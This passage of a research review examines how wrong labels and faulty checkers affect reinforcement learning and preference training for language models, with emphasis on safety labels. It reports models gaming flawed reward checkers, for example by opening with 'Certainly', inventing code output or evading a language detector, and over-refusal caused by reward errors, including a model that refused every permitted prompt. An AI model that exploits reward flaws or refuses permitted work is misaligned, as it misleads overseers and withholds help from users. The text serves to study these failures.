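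*Noise-corrected GRPO* (2025) is less hopeful, proving that training on randomly flipped rewards improves the model but leaves it permanently worse than training on clean rewards would. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies, attributes the disagreement largely to a penalty for moving away from the starting model. With that penalty, training settles where the rewards and the penalty balance. Noise weakens the effect of the rewards, so the model ends up closer to where it started.

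In Rad and colleagues' experiment, false positives did more harm than false negatives at the same J. *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) tested combinations of the two rates in another coding experiment and found that performance held up well until both were high. The best test reward was 0.892 with both rates at 5%, 0.869 with both at 30% and 0.781 with both at 50%. The study warns against concluding from these results that one kind of error is generally worse, partly because it ran nearly every combination with only one random seed.

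### Wrong labels that the model can match

A wrong safety label stays wrong for every response to the prompt, so random flips imitate it poorly. In *Can LLMs Learn to Reason Robustly under Noisy Supervision?*, Yang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) tested persistently wrong labels on 800 mathematics problems. They call a wrong label inactive if the model never produces the labelled answer, and active if it sometimes does. To make inactive labels, they replaced the correct answer with text the model was very unlikely to write. To make active ones, they used wrong answers the model had just generated. The table shows Qwen3-4B-Base's average score on six mathematics tests, which was 24.8% before training.

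| Share of wrong labels | Inactive | Active |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 44.5% | 38.2% |
| 30% | 38.7% | 37.0% |
| 50% | 36.1% | 35.5% |
| 70% | 36.8% | 35.0% |
| 90% | 36.2% | 21.7% |

Inactive labels wasted data, but even when they made up 90% of the dataset, the model learned from the remaining 80 problems. Active labels at that rate left the model worse than before training. At lower rates, the two kinds had similar effects on mathematics, but active labels did more damage on tests of other subjects. With half the labels wrong, the average score on those tests was 57.2% for inactive labels and 49.1% for active ones.

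Zhu and Kang (2026), in *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, challenged earlier claims that models learn almost as well from wrong answers as from right ones. They used GPT-5 Pro and manual inspection to recheck a dataset of supposedly wrong answers, and found that 16.4% of it was unusable, mostly because the answers were correct. When trained on the remaining 12,769 problems, Qwen2.5-Math-7B did no better than a model rewarded only for formatting its answer correctly, and scored 8.5 to 10 points lower on three groups of benchmarks than when trained on clean data.

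Zhu and Kang then made half the labels wrong and tried five improved versions of GRPO. Two of these discard groups with identical rewards, and another corrects for the error rate, which the researchers supplied. None gained more than two points over ordinary GRPO on all the benchmarks, and all five scored 3.1 to 7.3 points below GRPO on clean data.

They also tested natural human errors in translating questions into database queries. They corrected 372 of 600 training examples, many of which were wrong because the questions were ambiguous or the data complicated. Across five models with 32 to 685 billion parameters, training on the corrected set instead of the original raised accuracy by 5.7 to 12.1 points. These errors resemble those in safety labels more than random flips do, but an error rate of 62% is far above most estimates for safety data.

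Zhu and Kang's training records also show that prompts with wrong labels can look easy. The wrong answers came from the model itself, so it matched them easily and earned an average reward 149% higher than on clean data. A method that selects prompts with low success rates would tend to skip these prompts and favor those whose wrong labels the model matches only occasionally. Training on those prompts can give a rare wrong response the largest update in its group.

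### Mistakes that the model can exploit

Systematic false positives can do more harm than their initial rate suggests, because the model can learn to trigger them. *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (Egashira, Vero and colleagues, 2026) built such mistakes into a checker for sums of decimal numbers. With a correct checker, both models' success rates rose from about 20% to about 90%.

False negatives mostly delayed learning, even when they were systematic. In an extreme test, the checker rejected every correct answer written in English. Qwen learned to answer in Chinese, and OLMo learned to evade the language detector with repetitive English words. Both then improved at arithmetic.

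False positives were more dangerous. When the checker accepted any response containing the word "Certainly", the model began its responses with that word and stopped improving early, because nearly every response earned the reward. When the trigger was "python", the model learned to write code and invent its output. According to Gupta and Joshi, final accuracy was 64.3% with "Certainly" and 0.6% with "python", compared with 85.6% under a correct checker. The difference depends largely on whether responses with the trigger are already better or worse than average. Responses containing "Certainly" were mostly sound, so rewarding them did less harm than rewarding "python", which reinforced a habit that conflicted with getting the sum right.

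The initial error rate was a poor predictor of the outcome. A checker that accepted approximate answers on both sides of the correct one led to a plateau. Accepting only those on one side produced fewer false positives but worse results, probably because it pushed the model to consistently overestimate or underestimate.

A model does not always learn to exploit false positives. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) examined existing mistakes in a set of unit tests. According to Gupta and Joshi's summary, the faulty tests inflated the training reward by 8.4 points but changed accuracy on new problems by only 0.2, and the false positives did not become more common over 800 steps.

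### Do wrong rewards do more harm on hard prompts?

The closest measurement in Gupta and Joshi's survey comes from outside reinforcement learning. A model that checked solutions without an answer key rejected 49.0% of correct ones in the hardest quarter of problems, but only 0.6% in the easiest quarter. If other judges make similar errors, choosing hard prompts also increases the share of wrong rewards.

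Even when a judge's error rate is constant, a larger share of the rewarded responses are wrong on hard prompts than on easy ones. Suppose a judge accepts every correct response and 10% of wrong ones. If the model is right 90% of the time, about 1% of the rewarded responses are wrong. If it is right 10% of the time, about 47% are wrong. These false positives partly cancel if they are scattered over many different wrong answers, but if they all share a feature, such as a stock opening, the model can learn it.

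The same reasoning may explain why false positives did more harm in Rad and colleagues' experiment, where the model initially failed most problems. With groups of eight responses and a prompt the model solves one time in eight, the average push toward correct responses is about 25% larger when the checker rejects 70% of correct responses than when it accepts 70% of wrong ones. For a prompt the model solves seven times in eight, the push is larger when the checker accepts wrong responses, because most responses are then correct and rejecting 70% of them corrupts more rewards.

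GRPO has a benefit over imitation when labels are wrong. In a group of eight, the advantages of the successful responses add up to 2.65 whether one response succeeds or seven do, so a wrong "refuse" label on a question the model usually answers has no more total influence than a correct label on a similar question. Imitation with plain cross-entropy would push seven times as hard on a label with a probability of one eighth as on one with a probability of seven eighths.

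Difficulty weighting can let a minority of wrong labels outweigh the correct ones. Suppose a model answers 1,000 similar harmless questions seven-eighths of the time, and 60 of them are wrongly labeled "refuse". Under ordinary GRPO, 940 questions push the model toward answering and each of the other 60 pushes equally hard toward refusing, so the model should move toward always answering. But the mislabeled questions have the lowest success rates, so they would make up 60 of the hardest 100, and training on only those 100 would push the model toward refusing.

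Weighting has a milder effect. If each question's weight is the square of its failure rate, the opposing pushes balance when the model answers about 80% of the time. This calculation assumes that every question affects the model's behavior on the others equally, which is only roughly true of real prompts.

### From checkable answers to safety

The safety reward in *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety* (Mu, Helyar and colleagues, 2024) shows where these mistakes can enter. The researchers, at OpenAI, sorted prompts into those the model should answer, those it should refuse briefly and those it should decline with empathy, such as requests about self-harm. A grader model estimated the probability that simple statements about each response were true, for example that it contained an apology or criticized the user. The reward added a weighted sum of these probabilities to the score from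 a reward model trained only for helpfulness. The researchers fitted the weights so that ideal responses would outrank flawed ones.

In human evaluations, 97.3% of the resulting model's responses contained no disallowed content, and it avoided over-refusal on 97.0% of permitted prompts. A model trained on human safety preferences scored 100% and 84.7% on the same two measures. Mu and colleagues also varied the size of the grader. The largest judged about 94% of the statements correctly, and the smallest 44%. Smaller graders left safety roughly unchanged but increased over-refusal. This is fairly direct evidence that reward mistakes can make a model refuse too much. The experiment did not vary the difficulty of the prompts, and it used PPO, an older algorithm that does not compare responses within a group.

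A mistake in sorting the prompts would be more systematic. Human labels agreed with the automatic ones on only 85% of the prompts that the automatic system marked as permitted. Some of the disagreements probably reflect wrong labels, and others contested cases. If the system sorts a harmless prompt into the wrong group, its rules penalize every helpful answer to that prompt and reward refusals. J is then close to −1 for that prompt, even if it is high across the dataset.

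Refusals are also easy to exploit, because a model can give one to any prompt. The first model that Mu and colleagues trained on human safety preferences refused every permitted prompt in their test and scored perfectly on safety. Only a third of the permitted training prompts included a refusal as a bad example, so the reward model scored refusals almost as highly as helpful answers. This could have happened even if every individual ranking was correct. The safety data made up only 1% of the reward model's training data, and adding refusals as bad examples fixed the problem.

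Newer designs try to prevent over-refusal but still depend on prompts being correctly sorted into harmful and harmless. In *Rethinking GRPO for Large Reasoning Model Safety Alignment* (2026), a reward model scores each response for safety, usefulness and honesty. Safety takes priority on harmful prompts, while on harmless ones a high safety score can't make up for low usefulness. *SAVeR²* (2026) also rewards the model's reasoning about whether a prompt is malicious. On harmless prompts, the model is rewarded for concluding that the request is acceptable and then answering it. If a harmless prompt were labeled harmful, the model would presumably be rewarded for concluding that the request is unacceptable, and it might then conclude the same about similar prompts.

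Continuous scores also weaken the protection GRPO gets from identical rewards. If seven responses score 0.70 and the eighth scores 0.72, dividing by the standard deviation still gives advantages of −0.38 and +2.65, even though a difference that small could easily be noise in the judge's scores.

AI agents face a similar risk of excessive caution. *RUBAS* (2026) proposes a rubric for agent safety and compares it with a simpler reward based on a guard model. The simpler reward is +1 for completing a task safely, −1 for completing it unsafely and −0.5 for not completing it. If the guard model wrongly flags a harmless task, the agent gets a higher reward by leaving it undone.

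In their survey, Gupta and Joshi report a study outside safety in which judges with an accuracy of 81% or less made the trained model worse than it was at the start, while those at 92% or above improved it. Open safety judges often score below 92% on benchmarks, but these thresholds may not apply to them, because the benchmarks contain wrong labels and the kind of mistake matters as much as the rate. A more accurate judge can't fix a flawed rubric. In another study in the survey, models trained with a strong judge met more of the rubric's criteria, but judges who did not see the rubric preferred the original model's responses on 78.4% of prompts.

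J has no single value for a contested prompt, because it depends on whose verdict counts as correct. Suppose 40% of raters would refuse a certain kind of request, and each of 1,000 such prompts has a label from one rater. Imitating the labels would teach the model to reproduce the raters' split, but ordinary GRPO would push it toward always answering. If the model already answers most of these prompts, the 400 labeled "refuse" look hardest. The hardest tenth would then all be labeled "refuse", and training on them would teach the model the minority's view.

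## How can hard examples be used without learning their wrong labels?

The safest way to use hard examples is to check their labels before giving them extra weight. A high loss is a good reason to recheck a label, but it does not reliably show that the label is wrong. Clearer policies and modified loss functions can address some of the remaining problems, though each depends on assumptions that safety data may not meet.

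### Checking the hardest labels

In the earlier set of 1,000 examples, 800 are easy and correct, 140 are hard and correct, and 60 have wrong labels. Suppose a reviewer has time to check 100 of them. If the model gives the wrong labels a probability of 0.1, those examples have the highest losses in the set, and checking the 100 examples with the highest losses finds all 60. If the model is undecided and gives the wrong labels a probability of 0.5, they tie with the 140 hard, correct examples, and the same check finds about 30. Checking 100 examples at random finds about six in either case.

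Reviewing the hardest examples instead of random ones matters more when reviewers make mistakes. A reviewer who misjudges 5% of labels would correct 57 of the 60 wrong labels among the 100 hardest examples and wrongly change two of the 40 correct ones, cutting errors from 60 to five. With 100 random examples, the same reviewer would correct five or six labels and wrongly change four or five, so the dataset would barely improve.

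It is still worth checking a random sample, because the hardest examples can't be used to estimate the error rate of the whole dataset. Six errors in a random sample of 100 would suggest an error rate between about 2% and 13%. A random sample can also catch wrong labels that look easy because raters repeated the same mistake. In the earlier example, 60 of the 70 harmless dose questions were wrongly labeled "refuse". A reviewer who checked only the hard examples would confirm the ten correct labels and miss the 60 wrong ones. Checking similar prompts whenever a hard label turns out to be correct would reveal those errors. Reviewers should also work without seeing the recorded label, since people tend to accept a label they are shown.

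### Removing or flipping suspect labels

Discarding the hardest examples takes less work than checking them, but it also removes correct examples that the model most needs to learn. Dropping the 100 hardest examples in the set above removes 40 correct ones and the 60 errors. This could do more harm if many of the correct examples removed show the same kind of attack. Suppose 15 of the correct examples disguise a harmful request as an exam answer to be marked, and the model gives "refuse" a probability of only 0.05 on them. Their losses would be higher than those of any wrong labels, so dropping even the 75 hardest examples would remove all 15. DORO and Selective DPO carry this risk, while RHO-LOSS and data maps reduce it by using a second signal alongside the loss.

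*Clean First, Align Later* (Yeh and Li, 2025) compared 13 ways of cleaning preference data in a benchmark, PrefCleanBench. Yeh and Li cleaned four datasets with each method, trained Llama-3-8B on the results with supervised fine-tuning and then DPO, and scored the trained models' responses with a separate reward model. The most successful method treated a pair as suspect if more than half of a committee of six public reward models scored the response recorded as worse higher than the other. The table shows the average reward after removing the suspect pairs or flipping their labels.

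| Dataset | Uncleaned | Suspect pairs removed | Suspect labels flipped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helpful and Harmless | 6.00 | 7.29 | 7.01 |
| UltraFeedback | 4.11 | 4.25 | 4.03 |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 6.32 | 8.48 | 3.18 |
| HelpSteer2 | 6.51 | 6.83 | 5.46 |

Removing the suspect pairs helped on all four datasets, while flipping their labels hurt on three. When Yeh and Li read 50 of the suspect pairs from HelpSteer2, they found that some had correct labels, which flipping would make wrong. Many others had prompts too vague to produce a good response, such as a bare greeting. Flipping also can't repair a safety pair in which both responses are harmful.

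Another method in the benchmark trains eight reward models on the dataset itself and removes the pairs on which they favor the recorded label least, which is close to discarding the hardest pairs. Yeh and Li used it to remove 10%, 20%, 30% and 40% of each dataset, and the average reward rose in only six of the 16 cases. The committee's advantage may come from the fact that its members weren't trained on the labels they checked.

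The PKU-SafeRLHF scores need some caution. Removing only the pairs that all six committee members rejected gave a reward of 3.27, about half the uncleaned score, even though the majority rule removes those same pairs and more. A gap that large suggests that results vary considerably between runs. The committee members and the final scorer are all reward models, so they may favor the same kinds of responses. The average reward also doesn't show whether a model scored higher by refusing harmful requests or by refusing more of everything.

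### Handling contested labels

Reviewers can't correct contested labels, so one remedy is to rewrite the policy until it settles the answer. Berlin and Swanda refined their constitutions by having models from different companies label the same conversations. Where the models disagreed, an AI tool traced the disagreement to a passage in the constitution and drafted a change. A person then accepted, edited or rejected the change, and the models labeled the conversations again.

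Berlin and Swanda tested the finished constitutions on WildChat, a collection of real ChatGPT conversations that they had not used for the refinement. Under a one-paragraph definition of harassment, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 disagreed about the user's intent in 24 of every 1,000 conversations. Under the full constitution, they disagreed in one. For nonviolent crime, the rate fell from 10 per 1,000 to 1.6. When Berlin and Swanda examined a sample of the remaining disagreements among three leading models, most were ambiguous cases. The models had relied on different passages of the same constitution, for example when a rule about slurs conflicted with an exception for educational material.

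More agreement among raters doesn't mean that a new rule is right. A rater who thinks hostile role-play about a celebrity is harmful will still think so after the policy permits it. A new rule can also make an old contested label wrong, so developers need to relabel the examples it affects.

If the developer doesn't want to take a side, the split of votes can serve as a soft target. Let v be the share of raters who would answer the prompt and p the model's probability of answering. Then

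loss = −v log p − (1 − v) log(1 − p)

and the push toward answering is v − p, which is zero when the model matches the raters. However, the loss doesn't reach zero at that point. With a 60–40 split, it bottoms out at 0.67, while a clear case at p = 0.9 has a loss of 0.11. A method that selects examples by loss would therefore keep choosing the contested prompt after the model had nothing left to learn from it. Subtracting the minimum loss fixes this. So does basing the weight on the gap between v and p. With a weight of (v − p)², the model still settles at a 60% chance of answering, not the 53% that the fixed weight gave.

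Vote shares require several ratings per prompt, and a few ratings give only a rough estimate. If 40% of a large pool of raters would refuse a prompt, three raters chosen at random will all agree 28% of the time, and the prompt will then look uncontested. A model that matches the pool's votes perfectly will also refuse that prompt in 40% of conversations and answer it in the rest, which probably no rater wanted.

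The closest evidence on soft labels comes from *RE-PO* (Cao, Xu and colleagues, 2025), which estimates them instead of collecting votes. The method alternates between estimating the probability that each preference label is correct and training on those probabilities as soft labels. Each estimate combines the probability the model currently gives the recorded label with the annotator's estimated reliability, which is then updated to the average estimate across that person's labels. If an annotator is 90% reliable but the model gives the recorded label a probability of 0.1, the label's estimated probability of being correct is 0.5. The pair's weight in the gradient then falls from 0.9 under DPO to 0.4.

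RE-PO raised win rates on AlpacaEval 2 by up to seven percentage points, which gives some support to softening labels. But it assumes that every pair of responses has one true preference. An annotator who often holds a minority view would look unreliable, and training would gradually discount their labels. For contested safety labels, this could be worse than a majority vote, because the model's own predictions help determine which annotators are treated as reliable.

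A third remedy is to train the model to give replies between refusal and full compliance, like those in the FalseReject dataset. Raters who disagree about whether to refuse a request may both accept such a reply. Training on FalseReject's examples made Llama-3-8B more useful on difficult OR-Bench prompts, but the experiment changed both the prompts and the style of reply, so it can't show how much the style contributed. Some requests, such as one for the exact proportions of an explosive, have no useful middle reply. Where one exists, the judge model needs a rule for scoring it, since safety judges often disagree about partial compliance.

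### Conservative and robust DPO

Checking will miss some errors, so a developer may also want a loss function that allows for them. Ray Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan (2024), in *Provably Robust DPO*, compared two that take an assumed error rate, ε. Conservative DPO, which they credit to Eric Mitchell, applies label smoothing:

conservative loss = −(1 − ε) log p − ε log(1 − p)

Conservative DPO uses the soft-target formula with the same v = 1 − ε for every pair. The push is 1 − ε − p, where p is again the probability that the response recorded as better wins. With ε = 0.1, the push reaches zero at p = 0.9, a margin of log 9, or about 2.2. Above that point, the loss pushes the margin back down. Conservative DPO therefore limits how confident the model can become about any label, right or wrong, but it barely reduces the push on a misranked pair.

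Robust DPO, which Ray Chowdhury and colleagues proposed, subtracts the second term instead of adding it:

robust loss = [−(1 − ε) log p + ε log(1 − p)] / (1 − 2ε)

Robust DPO changes the push on each pair to 1 − p + ε/(1 − 2ε), where p is the probability the model gives to the response labeled better and ε is the share of labels that are wrong. With ε = 0.1, this adds 0.125 to the push on every pair. On average, the change corrects for the wrong labels, even though it also increases the push from mislabeled pairs. Suppose 10 of 100 similar pairs are mislabeled and the model gives the truly better response a probability of 0.9. Under ordinary DPO, the 90 correct labels push with a total of 90 × 0.1 = 9 and the 10 wrong ones push back with 10 × 0.9 = 9, so learning stops. Under robust DPO, the totals are 20.25 and 10.25. The difference is 10, the same push that 100 correct labels would produce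 under ordinary DPO.

The cancellation requires the pairs to be similar enough for one update to affect them all. If the model can memorize a mislabeled pair separately, robust DPO pushes harder for this than ordinary DPO would, and the push never falls to zero.

Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Unbiased Alignment for Large Language Models with Noisy Preferences*, derived a third loss, UDPO. Apart from a constant, it is

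UDPO loss = −log[(1 − ε)p + ε(1 − p)]

The expression in brackets is the probability of the recorded label if a fraction ε of true labels were flipped. When the model gives the recorded label a very low probability, the loss in effect treats the label as flipped, and the push fades. The table compares the push on a pair under each loss with ε = 0.1.

| Margin | DPO | Conservative DPO | Robust DPO | UDPO |
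|---|---|---|---|---|
| −3 (misranked) | 0.95 | 0.85 | 1.08 | 0.26 |
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.63 | 0.40 |
| +3 (correctly ranked) | 0.05 | −0.05 | 0.17 | 0.04 |

UDPO thus has an effect in the same direction as FocalPO's, but much larger. If the wrong labels among the 1,000 examples are at p = 0.1, UDPO lowers their share of the total push from 33% under plain cross-entropy to 21%. If they are at p = 0.5, their share is 21% under either loss, because UDPO's push also depends only on p.

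### When one error rate doesn't fit

A single error rate describes safety labels poorly if mistakes are concentrated in borderline cases. Suppose 800 pairs are clear, with 2.5% of their labels wrong, and 200 are borderline, with 40% wrong. The overall error rate is 10%, so the developer sets ε to 0.1, but neither robust nor conservative DPO then suits either group. If the model treats the pairs within each group alike, ordinary DPO settles at a margin of 0.41 on the borderline pairs, because 60% of the labels point one way and 40% the other. Robust DPO raises this only to 0.51. On the clear pairs, its correction is too strong, and the margin grows without limit even though some labels disagree. Conservative DPO lowers the margin from 3.7 to 2.0 on the clear pairs and from 0.41 to 0.32 on the borderline ones.

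UDPO partly solves this problem. Wang and colleagues proved that its best solution is still the one for correct labels if ε is higher than the true error rate, so a developer can set ε to 0.4 and cover both groups. However, UDPO then almost ignores correct labels with which the model strongly disagrees. At a margin of −3, the push on the model is only about a fifth of its maximum, so the model would learn slowly from a rare, correctly labeled attack. UDPO also handles contested labels badly. If 40% of careful raters would refuse, UDPO with ε = 0.4 treats their votes as errors and trains the model to answer every time.

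Another approach estimates a separate error rate, ε, for each pair. Xu, Ye and colleagues (2026) do this in *When Human Preferences Flip* with a method they call FA-DPO. It uses essentially the same loss as UDPO, but a small model predicts ε from features such as response length. A pair has no influence at ε = 0.5, and above that it trains the model to favor the response labeled worse, so the method can in principle correct a group of pairs in which most labels are wrong.

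The next table combines results from two experiments that used different kinds of label error. Wang and colleagues flipped labels at random in the helpfulness part of Anthropic's Helpful and Harmless data and trained Llama-3.2-3B. Xu and colleagues flipped labels in UltraFeedback according to the content of each pair and trained Llama-3.1-8B. The figures are win rates against the model before preference training, so they are comparable only within a column.

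| Method | Random, 0% added | Random, 20% | Random, 40% | Content-based, 20% | Content-based, 40% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 85.4% | 80.4% | 69.8% | 62.9% | 56.1% |
| Conservative DPO | 85.3% | 80.2% | 70.9% | 64.5% | 56.1% |
| Robust DPO | 88.0% | 89.3% | 84.4% | 59.8% | 55.9% |
| UDPO | 90.8% | 90.4% | 85.6% | – | – |
| FA-DPO | – | – | – | 65.1% | 68.5% |

Robust DPO did well against random flips, which its formula assumes, but no better than ordinary DPO against flips that depended on content. Conservative DPO made little difference against either kind. FA-DPO's large advantage at 40% is encouraging, but it probably overstates how much the method would help with real raters' errors. Xu and colleagues generated the flips with the same type of formula that FA-DPO uses to predict them, and the predictions closely matched the true flip probabilities. Real raters might err because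 of an alarming word in the prompt, which response length would not reveal.

On datasets with no added flips, the evidence for robust DPO is mixed. Robust DPO beat ordinary DPO in an experiment by Wang and colleagues, who tuned every method, but in Yeh and Li's benchmark it had a lower average reward on all four uncleaned datasets. On PKU-SafeRLHF, it scored 4.90, compared with 6.32 for ordinary DPO. Removing the pairs that the committee rejected raised robust DPO's score to 6.04, still below ordinary DPO's score without cleaning.

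### Learned weights and safety results

A developer can train a small network to set each pair's weight instead of choosing a formula. Developers usually adjust the weights until the main model does well on a small set of clean labels. *Metadata-Free Meta-Reweighted Direct Preference Optimization Under Noisy Preference Labels* (Qu, Li and Yuan, 2026) replaces the clean labels with a consistency test. The researchers translated each prompt into Chinese and back, and rewarded weights that led the main model to prefer the same response for both versions.

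On the Helpful and Harmless data with 20% of labels flipped at random, the network gave correct pairs an average weight of 0.54 and flipped pairs 0.39. With 40% flipped, the averages were 0.52 and 0.50, so the weights barely distinguished correct pairs from flipped ones. The model trained with these weights still beat ordinary DPO in both cases. It won 65% of comparisons and lost 20% with 20% of labels flipped, and won 41% and lost 17% with 40% flipped. Conservative DPO did worse than ordinary DPO, winning 19% of comparisons and losing 39% with 20% flipped.

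The consistency test can miss systematic errors. A model that has learned to refuse every question about doses will also refuse the translated questions, so it passes the test. Clean labels would expose the mistake if the clean set included such questions. Rechecking even a few hundred borderline prompts may therefore be more useful for safety data than Qu and colleagues' results suggest. Their method generally matched or beat a version that used clean labels.

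Most of these experiments measured general preference, but Ji and Wan (2026) reported a safety result in *TLRS-DPO*. Their method adds a penalty on tokens in a rejected response that the model has made unusually probable since training began. Llama Guard classified 86.8% of the resulting model's responses as safe, compared with 76.2% for ordinary DPO. In a separate test, flipping 20% of the labels lowered the method's AlpacaEval 2 result by 2.9%, compared with 8.7% for DPO.

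These two results don't show that the method is safe under label noise, because Ji and Wan measured the safety rate without adding any wrong labels. A high safety rate could also come from over-refusal. The method might make a mislabeled pair more harmful. If the rejected response to the paracetamol question is actually the good one, the extra penalty could fall on the tokens that state the safe dose.

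### An experiment that would separate the causes

A team with a modest budget could test whether giving hard examples more weight makes a model learn to refuse prompts it should answer. It would need about 4,000 training prompts, half harmful and half harmless, with labels that at least two people had checked against a written policy. Many of the harmless prompts should resemble harmful ones, because leaving those out causes over-refusal even without the extra weight. Contested prompts should go in a separate set, where the team can compare the model's responses with the spread of raters' views.

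The team would then make four versions of the training labels:

- all labels correct;
- 400 labels flipped at random;
- 400 labels flipped among 1,000 borderline prompts, equally in both directions;
- 400 harmless prompts changed from "answer" to "refuse".

People should identify borderline prompts by rating how close each one is to the policy's limits. Using the model's loss instead would make the borderline errors hard by design. Each flipped label also needs a matching response, written by the same model as the correct ones so that its style doesn't give it away. The last version increases the total number of refusals, which could raise over-refusal even if none were wrong. A control version that replaces 400 of the harmless prompts with correctly labeled harmful ones would account for that.

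On each version, the team would train one model normally, one with the fixed weight (1 − p)², one on the hardest half and one on a random half. It should measure difficulty after flipping the labels, since a developer who doesn't know which labels are wrong would have to work from the noisy ones. The two runs on half the data need the same number of examples and training steps, and both should shuffle their examples. With three random seeds, the five versions require 60 runs, which is practical for small models.

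Im and Li (2025) proved in *How Well Can Preference Optimization Generalize Under Noisy Feedback?* that, for a simplified model early in preference training, random label flips do little harm when the two kinds of example are well separated and the dataset is large. The tolerable flip rate approaches one half as the dataset grows, but far more data is needed when the two kinds overlap. Random flips on clear prompts should therefore do the least damage, and a small pilot dataset could exaggerate their effect.

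The team should recheck the test set's labels and use the set to measure attack success, over-refusal and agreement with the injected wrong labels. Attack success and over-refusal show whether the model behaves worse, while agreement shows whether it learned those particular errors. To measure agreement, the team would test the model on the mislabeled training prompts and new paraphrases of them, and count how often it does what the wrong label records. Following the wrong label only on the original prompts would indicate memorization, while following it on the paraphrases would mean that the model had generalized the error. The team should compare these counts with those for a model trained on correct labels, which will sometimes make the same mistakes. The judge that scores the responses should have played no part in labeling the training data, and people should check a sample of its verdicts.

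The most informative result is how much more harm the wrong labels do with difficulty weighting than without it. For example, they might raise over-refusal from 10% to 13% in ordinary training and from 15% to 26% with weighting. Weighting alone would then add five points, wrong labels alone would add three, and combining them would add another eight. With 1,000 harmless test prompts and refusal rates near 20%, sampling error could shift that eight-point estimate by about five points in either direction, so the team would want a larger test set to detect smaller effects.

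The team could then repeat the training for the most harmful combination, once after people recheck the labels of the 400 hardest examples and once after they recheck 400 chosen at random. Comparing the two runs would measure how much it helps to use loss to choose which labels to review. Another run that discards the 400 hardest examples, tested on rare types of attack, would measure how much performance suffers when those examples are removed without review.
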